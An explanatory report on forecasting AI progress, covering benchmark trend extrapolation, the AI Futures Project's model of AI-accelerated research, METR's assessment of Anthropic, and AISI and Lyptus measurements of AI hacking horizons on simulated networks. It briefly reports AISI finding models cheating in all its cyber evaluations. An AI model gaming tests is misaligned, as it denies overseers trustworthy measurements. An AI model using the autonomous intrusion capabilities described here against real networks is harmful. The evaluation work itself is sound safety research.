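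On RE-Bench, the human forecasters did much better than the statistical forecast. The statistical forecast used scores from METR, which had put little effort into getting the best performance out of the models, so Pimpale and colleagues warned that their estimate might be too low. The choice of scaffold can change a score by more than any of these forecasting errors. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

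They also forecast that AI would score 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, about a year later than it actually did. Their 95% interval contained the actual date, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which made a miss unlikely.

There was little in the backtest to suggest that the Cybench forecast could be off by 16 points. Some of the backtest's test periods were only two months long, while the real forecasts looked almost a year ahead. It also used mostly question-answering tests, and Cybench requires a model to work through many steps with tools. Nearly all the data came from models that predated the shift to reasoning. The authors named that shift as a reason to expect faster progress than they forecast.

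### What one number leaves out

A single ability score predicts most benchmark results fairly well. In the Rosetta Stone study, it explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. But some errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Claude models tended to do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Claude's advantage in software has persisted across most generations, while its weakness in mathematics may be shrinking.

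A better model could fix part of this problem by estimating several abilities for each AI system instead of one. Epoch AI already publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, but *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The indices can therefore show that one company's models are unusually good at mathematics, but not that AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software. The general index also contains so few security benchmarks that Epoch AI had to add 34 to build the cybersecurity version. A forecast of the general index is therefore weak evidence about hacking.

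*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more fundamentally that nobody has shown that one point of AI ability is always the same improvement, in the way that one degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. The index's equal steps come from the choice of curve. If we define a new measure of ability, A = e^C, and replace C with ln A in the equation, every predicted score stays the same, but a steady gain of 0.55 units a year in C becomes exponential growth of 73% a year in A. Benchmark scores alone can't show which description is right, however much the curve is refined.

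The choice of scale can affect claims that progress is speeding up, but not forecasts of benchmark scores, which are identical on both scales. It could entirely account for a gradual acceleration, but not a sudden one like the break in April 2024, because changing the scale smoothly multiplies the growth rates just before and just after the break by the same amount. But with only a few record-setting models on each side of a break, a gradual acceleration can look like a sudden one.

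### The August 2026 audit

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, asked whether public records are good enough to support forecasts like these. The audit covered 62 selected AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, with a cut-off of 12 August. Only seven of the systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Of the 27 systems with private weights, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. The other 35 systems had downloadable weights and compute estimates, but none had a METR time horizon.

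A statistical model could fill in the missing compute figures, but it would have to assume that the systems without figures resemble those with them. That assumption is probably wrong, because whether a figure is missing depends on which company built the system and when. Only disclosure or better outside estimates would solve this. Forecasters can avoid the problem by using release dates instead of compute, as Pimpale and colleagues did, but then they can't calculate what would happen if growth in compute slowed.

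The links between benchmark versions were also uncertain. Across seven models that METR had measured on both its old and revised task suites, Costa found that each doubling of the horizon on the old suite corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. That would shorten the old doubling time of 165 days to 137, close to the 131 that METR reported, but the 95% interval for the link gives a range of 119 to 162 days.

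A better statistical method could account for measurement error in both versions, which Costa's simple regression did not. That would make the uncertainty estimate more accurate but not necessarily smaller. To reliably detect a 10% difference in how the two versions stretch the scale, testers would need to run about 31 models with a wide range of ability on both.

Sometimes a benchmark contains errors that lower the highest achievable score. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the original FrontierMath problems in the first three tiers, and now treats 57% as the highest possible score on them. On that basis, the 40.7% score at the end of 2025 was about 71% of the maximum. The score of about 80% that Cotra expected on the original problems was therefore impossible, and the 94% that Todd reports presumably refers to the corrected set. Old scores are easy to rescale, but only after people have checked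 the problems by hand.

Finally, Costa found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%, came from METR. This probably overstates the dependence on METR. The audit has METR results for 26 systems, so the 52 appear to be a 50% and an 80% time horizon for each system, both from the same fitted curve. Counting only one METR result per system gives 26 of 45, or 58%. Costa also chose the systems partly to compare compute with time horizons, which raises METR's share.

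Epoch AI's index has a wider base of 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 of them itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' own reports for 14. Even so, a flaw shared by one organisation's tests affects all of its results, and no statistical model can make those results independent evidence. Independent evidence would require a second organisation to measure the same systems with different tasks.

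AI companies may have much fuller benchmark records than the public does. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that Anthropic applies Epoch AI's method to a mix of internal and public benchmarks. Outside forecasters can use such results only if the company publishes them, and they need the underlying scores as well to check them.

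## The AI Futures Project's model of AI speeding up AI research

Extending the trend in a capability index can't predict what happens if AI systems take over part of the work of building their successors, because the index records how fast AI has improved but not why. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, tries to forecast this by modeling the causes of AI progress. It published its AI Futures Model at the end of December 2025 and revised its forecasts three times over the following year.

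### How the model works

The model tracks the leading AI company's "effective compute", which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms can produce the same results with a tenth of the computing power, a company that keeps the same chips has ten times the effective compute.

The pace of software research depends on coding labour from human engineers and AI agents, computing power for experiments, and "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments. As effective compute grows, agents can do more of the coding and later make more of the choices about what to try. That speeds up research, which improves the software and raises effective compute again. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the key question to be whether this loop can accelerate with a fixed supply of chips. It will slow down instead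 if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the labour AI adds.

The group forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is AI good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The first two definitions depend on a choice that no company is likely to face, so people could disagree about when those milestones were reached.

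Some of the model's inputs are measurements, such as METR's time horizons and the companies' revenue, and others are guesses. The forecasters have to guess what time horizon an automated coder would have, because nobody has observed one. They also have to guess how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that rate was about 30% higher than that of his colleague Eli Lifland. Each forecaster runs the model with their own values, so their dates differ.

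### How *AI 2027* compared with 2025

The group wrote *AI 2027* in April 2025 with the help of an older model. AI progress in the scenario was faster than some of its authors expected. A superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, arrives in March 2027 in the scenario, while Lifland's median was 2030.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with events up to the end of 2025. Overall, the quantitative measures moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the group prefers to average within each category first.

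Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind the scenario, which predicted 85% by mid-2025, while the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. AI's speed-up of software research was behind, mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of the early-2025 speed-up.

The group gives two scores for its forecast of METR's 80% time horizon on coding tasks. The horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph that the group originally published, but that curve contained an error and didn't show what the model had predicted. The group therefore also compared the horizon with a central trajectory from the model runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, and found that it grew at 1.04 times that trajectory's pace. The 1.04 score is a test of the model, but 0.66 is the fairer measure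 of the group's forecasting record because the published graph was the forecast that readers saw.

The group's two models also differ in the horizon the scenario requires. In the older model, matching the speed of *AI 2027* requires an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In the newer one, a trajectory of the same speed has a horizon of about a year by then. Time horizons alone therefore can't show whether AI progress is keeping pace with the scenario.

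### The April and August revisions

When the AI Futures Model came out, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. One of the model's authors, replying to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, was eager for real-world data on how much AI speeds up research before full automation, because the group could compare it with the model's output.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 2 April 2026, moved the two medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030. METR's revised task suite had shown faster growth in the horizon, and newly tested systems such as Claude Opus 4.6 had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his median doubling time for the horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one,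 because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by more than six months.

Simple extrapolation would still give a later date than Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 65 minutes. Getting from there to a working year takes almost 11 doublings, which at four months each would last until autumn 2029. His median therefore relies on the horizon growing faster over time.

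In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called these weaknesses "huge". No one knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and people disagree strongly about how much the horizon's growth should speed up. The August update therefore added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which the forecasters trust most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

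In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. (An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so subtracting one leaves the part that AI adds.) Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

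The formula gives dates about three years apart depending on which measurement of current uplift is used. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4, and the growth in such surveys, after a correction for an unusually strong model, implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Those figures give May 2027. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on the bottom of the range in a METR study. Starting from 1.04 and doubling every five months gives spring 2030. METR thought the study understated uplift, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

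METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

The August forecasts were only slightly earlier than the April ones. Kokotajlo had become more confident because methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for an automated coder. But he had chosen the uncertain inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The methods' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three separate studies would be. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the later SAR milestone would be reached before 2029.

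### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The real-world data came on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Over eleven weeks, its staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

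The main public measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

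The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the scores of released models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace. Adding the latest internal models makes that interpretation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

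METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

### The November forecast

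Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. A rough calculation gives the same result: if progress overall is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, the AI-driven speed-up is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Even in Kokotajlo's August distribution, the fastest in the group, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance. The group now considered the AI-driven speed-up to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

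Speeding up all progress by that much requires researchers' work to speed up far more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers a case where AI doubles the overall pace. Suppose better software provides half of the growth in effective compute and extra chips the other half. If the growth in chips stays the same, software has to improve three times as fast to double total growth.

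Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace of software progress is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). Tripling the pace without extra compute therefore takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra uses a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises the labour multiple to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

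Lifland and colleagues all concluded that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their update used several methods to date the SAR:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
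| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from a model that had just failed a test, and only from the runs with a speed-up that large, which were fewer than 4% of the total even with Kokotajlo's settings. Those that also had a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 gave a later date. The other methods don't have this problem, but most of them rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they could all be wrong together.

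The group reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong with its model. It considered both wrong input values and structural flaws, and called the analysis highly preliminary. One clue is that in the runs that matched METR's estimate, AI usually had better research taste than the group's simple extrapolation predicted, and in the median case it had matched a typical human researcher by September 2026. Lifland and colleagues also infer that each point on the Epoch index has recently added more uplift than earlier points did.

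The August update contains other possible causes. Kokotajlo had used a coding uplift of 2, although Anthropic's staff had reported 4. If the staff were right, he discounted their estimate too heavily. Brendan Halstead had warned that some of the model's input data was from the previous December and might miss above-trend progress in 2026. Outdated starting values had also made forecasts too low in the AI Digest survey.

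### How much the METR estimate can support

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that material had been redacted. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

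The redactions make the 80% in the 1.7 figure harder to check than the doubling. Readers can see the index scores behind the doubling and argue about the analysis. But according to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are redacted, so outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full report.

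There is little sign that Anthropic was trying to inflate the number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that in August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A confidential version gave a central estimate slightly under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress plausibly caused by AI as a warning level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

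Even without redactions, a measurement this noisy shouldn't convince someone who trusted the August model that AI had sped up progress by a factor of at least 1.7. Someone who had given that a 4% chance should move to 50% only if METR's evidence was 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without one (0.96/0.04). METR's own range makes that doubtful. If overall progress was only 1.3 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up was 1.24. That would have surprised few people, since Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. But the 4% came from a model with many guessed inputs, and its authors had reason to doubt it before METR's report appeared. It was therefore reasonable for them to change their forecasts a lot, even though the evidence didn't establish a speed-up of 1.7.

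*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) offers extra computing power for experiments as a rival explanation for the acceleration. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings before noticing that METR had ruled out training compute as the main cause but had not ruled out experiment compute. If experiment compute had reached twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast under Greenblatt's model, with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such an increase is likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. AI would then still be an indirect cause, but a much smaller uplift to researchers would explain the same acceleration.

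Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that staff report. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI surveyed its researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of their team's computing power, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. This comparison is somewhat too strict, because GPT-5.2 was already useful and the question doesn't measure the help it gave. Even so, 1.3 and 12 are so far apart that at least one of the two surveys must be a poor guide to the uplift that Cotra's calculation requires.

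Google's recent progress is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its Gemini 4 models caught up with the leaders in public tests, although many people had assumed its internal models were behind. Catching up should have been difficult if help from internal models largely determined the pace of progress. Tadepalli concedes that Google may still be behind on unreleased models.

### Erdil's slower forecast

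METR's assessment did not address the step from automated AI research to AI that surpasses experts in every field. Ege Erdil, who has since joined Google DeepMind, disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about this step. In a debate on 27 November hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil had earlier argued that full automation was several decades away, but his median is now 2040, which is much sooner.

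Erdil's main doubt is about the "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software on a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. An explosion would require this loop to continue through many orders of magnitude, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too weak to justify a probability above 10% to 20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo replies that AI's present weaknesses, such as needing a lot of data to learn a skill, would disappear fairly quickly once AI had automated the research.

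METR's findings are only indirect evidence in this dispute. They suggest that AI can speed up research at one company, but a year of faster progress can't show how long the loop would last. Tadepalli thinks people who expected a shortage of data outside AI research to limit progress have no reason to change their minds. Davidson partly disagrees, treating the report as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer and moderate evidence that an explosion would follow.

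Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR that year somewhat below 50%. Those forecasts are so close that the outcome will hardly distinguish between them. Erdil's predictions for 2027 are easier to check. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. But someone who expects superintelligence that year would predict the same things, so if they happen, they will be little evidence for Erdil's view over that one.

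## Measuring the pace of AI hacking ability: the AISI and Lyptus trends

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion can't be scored for at least a year, but governments already have to prepare for AI systems that can hack, so they need to know how much these systems will improve over the next few months. The respondents who underestimated Cybench in the AI Digest survey had no time-horizon trend for hacking to consult. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, later produced one. So did Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, and Sean Peters, a software engineer who paid for the tests himself.

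The latest doubling times are all close to five months. The time horizons differ far more, from six minutes to over ten hours, and much of that gap comes from differences in test setup.

### How AISI measures a hacking horizon

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes the method. In each self-contained task, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target that AISI set up for the test. The tasks cover skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and exploiting flaws in websites. A real attack needs other skills too. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest.

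Like METR, AISI relates each model's success rate to how long tasks take humans, but here it reports the 80% horizon instead of the 50% one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it should succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The stricter threshold gives much shorter horizons, as it did for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks.

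Each attempt may use at most 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI applies the same cap to every model so that it can compare new results with old ones. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

The drawback is that horizons measured under a token cap are too short. In its tests on simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably keep improving with more. It also uses a simple scaffold, which lowers the results further.

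### From eight months to 4.7

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, at both the 50% and the 80% threshold. By February 2026 its estimate for the 80% horizon was 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Over a year, the two rates give quite different results from the same starting point of 16 minutes:

- 16 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 45 minutes
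- 16 × 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 94 minutes

After two years, the first rate gives about two hours and the second about nine.

AISI doesn't make such projections itself. It fits an exponential curve to the results of the most capable models at each date, and writes that the curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". But it also says it tracks the rate to help governments prepare, and using a doubling time to plan for next year requires extrapolation.

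Two models that AISI tested in spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether the results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI did not publish its 4.7-month estimate until May, together with the results that exceeded it, so nobody outside AISI could have used it as a forecast.

By early July, AISI put the horizon of the best models at roughly two hours under the same cap. Doubling every 4.7 months from 16 minutes would have given only about one hour by then. This comparison exaggerates the forecast's error, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best model at hacking when it came out, so the true starting point was higher than 16 minutes.

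To check whether a single model was driving the trend, AISI left out each model in turn. The doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At those rates, 16 minutes would become 122 or 84 minutes after a year, a much smaller difference than between the November and February estimates. Because the check varied only the models, any error in the tasks, human times or token cap would remain.

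METR's data provide a partly independent check on AISI's trend. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since OpenAI's o1-preview, or every 4 months if Mythos Preview is included. METR uses different tasks, though some also involve security, and both organisations test many of the same models. The agreement between the two trends makes it less likely that AISI's choice of tasks produced the fast trend, but it is weaker evidence about what the next model will do.

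### Only six long tasks

AISI's suite has too few hard tasks to measure the limits of the best models. The longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

If a model hardly ever fails, the results can't show its horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%. To estimate the uncertainty in a horizon, AISI randomly resamples the tasks and runs in its results 1,000 times, repeating some and leaving out others, and recalculates the horizon each time. If a model passed every long task, every resample also contains only passes on long tasks. The data therefore put almost no upper limit on Mythos Preview's horizon.

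Even the lower limit is less certain than a perfect record suggests. A model with an 80% chance of solving any given task of this length would solve all six 26% of the time (0.8⁶). (This counts each task once, because repeated attempts at one task reveal little about other tasks.) AISI also has results on shorter tasks, which help to estimate the curve. But it has only a few human times for the six longest tasks, and different experts might have been much faster or slower.

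Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. In April, AISI found that an earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year before. That test allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times the cap used to estimate time horizons. Improvement in the model since then may explain part of the gap between that result and its perfect record on the longest tasks. Another likely reason is that some tasks take an expert little time but require rare knowledge.

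### How the token cap affects the trend

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. At 4.7 months per doubling, the same sevenfold increase would take about 13 months of progress.

A token cap affects long tasks most because they need more tokens, so a model can run out on one that it would otherwise have solved. AISI compared the lengths of 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each one. Tasks that take a person a minute typically needed thousands of tokens, and tasks that take an hour needed millions. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite needed at least 10 million. The relationship is loose, though, since Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks with no more than 2.5 million.

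The cap mattered less for older models. AISI explained in March that many of them soon lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from a mistake, so a larger budget mostly just cost more. Newer models make better use of the extra tokens, so the cap lowers their horizons more. It therefore makes progress look slower, as well as making each model look weaker.

For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the doubling time at the lower budget were 4.7 months, it would be about 2.9 months (4.7/1.6) at the higher one. This is only an illustration, because AISI's 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period. Over another year at those rates, the time horizon would grow from 2 hours to about 12 at the lower budget, and from 14 hours to almost 240 at the higher one.

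The higher budget is more relevant to the threat from a determined attacker, because few people trying to break into a valuable network would stop at the lower one. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so 2.5 million tokens would cost roughly $2 at the same rate.

But the 14-hour horizon is the less reliable of the two measurements. It is longer than the 12-hour task that AISI listed in May as the longest in its suite, and AISI said then that it couldn't calculate horizons without the cap. The July analysis uses a "penalised" fit, which discourages extreme curves and so gives a finite answer even when a model fails very few tasks, though the answer depends more on the penalty when there are fewer failures.

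Extra tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI finds that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing whether an attack succeeded. Hacking is one of the fields where a tight token budget most understates what models can do.

Cheating can make horizons too long, because if testers miss a run in which a model got the answer without doing the task, they will count it as a success. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

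### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack without help. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, and the attack has seven steps. In both, the model starts with access to the network, and nobody is defending it.

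*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges. Each tenfold increase in the computing budget raised performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of a plateau. None of those models completed either range. By July, several newer models had completed The Last Ones, but none with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

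The table shows how many complete attacks each model AISI tested in spring 2026 carried out in ten attempts. The earlier result for Mythos Preview comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and the others come from AISI's May post and Epoch AI.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 3 |
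| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0 |

The two versions of Mythos Preview are checkpoints, copies of the same model saved at different points in its development. AISI notes that estimates of the best models' ability can therefore change without a new product. The GPT-5.5 result also changed from the two successes in ten attempts that Axios first reported.

Ten attempts are too few to establish the gain on The Last Ones. If both versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time. The three successes on Cooling Tower add some evidence that the newer version is better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about 15 security benchmarks into an index, also found the newer version much stronger.

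On that index, the newer version was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Epoch AI's result supports AISI's finding that both models exceeded the trend, but it isn't fully independent, because the index includes AISI's tasks and The Last Ones.

After Mythos Preview completed both ranges, AISI built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results on the hardest so far, Zero Energy. This range has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network every time they completed a run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

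Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing power. The model had no human help, but a setup error gave it a head start, OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, and no security team was there to detect it. The results are therefore evidence of what the model can do against an unmonitored network, but much weaker evidence of what it could do against a well-defended company.

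Zero Energy can't provide a new doubling time, because GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and the two Astra models always succeeded. The results show that the Astra models passed a level of ability that GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't reached, but not by how much. They do help with the question that AISI left open in May. Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which suggested an isolated jump. But the Astra models' success on Zero Energy shows that progress continued after that.

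### The Lyptus and Peters studies

Lyptus Research measured hacking horizons on 291 tasks. Ten security professionals helped estimate how long each task would take. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes the main results. The 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. The two newest models from leading companies, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

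Those horizons also depend on the token cap, which was 2 million. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with a budget of 10 million tokens. At 5.7 months per doubling, the same increase would take about ten months of progress.

Lyptus's researchers think this means they are underestimating the rate of progress. One model's result isn't enough to show that, because if a larger budget multiplied every model's horizon by 3.4, the trend line would move up without becoming steeper. Their conclusion also requires evidence that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, which AISI's July study provides.

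Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, had found a similar pace but a far shorter horizon. Peters tested models on 552 tasks from five benchmarks, ranging from single commands that take an expert about a second to a competition problem that took the fastest team 25 hours. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, but it was only six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, when METR's figure for software tasks was about an hour.

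Part of the tenfold gap comes from the human completion times that Peters used. For the competition tasks, Peters had real times only from the first team to solve each Cybench problem, and these also guided the AI-assisted estimates for other tasks. Such teams are much faster than a typical professional. If a professional would take five times as long, every horizon should be five times longer. In reply to a reader, Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason for the low figure.

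The tests also gave each model only one attempt per task and, on the competition problems, only 15 or 25 uses of its tools. Peters suggests two other possible reasons: hacking gives models less useful feedback than programming does, and a single wrong step can ruin an attack.

In late 2025, Peters and Jack Payne planned a larger version, with repeated attempts, a professional's time estimates and two more benchmarks based on real software flaws. Lyptus's study used the same seven benchmarks and put Opus 4.6 at 3.2 hours, 32 times Peters's six minutes. Opus 4.6 was released eight months after the newest model in the first study, and doubling every five months would have given only about 18 minutes. Progress had sped up, but a 32-fold increase in eight months would mean doubling every seven weeks. The changes in human times and test conditions probably explain most of the difference.

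The table compares the doubling times.

| Estimate | Period | Threshold | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | 5 months |
| Lyptus | From 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus | From 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
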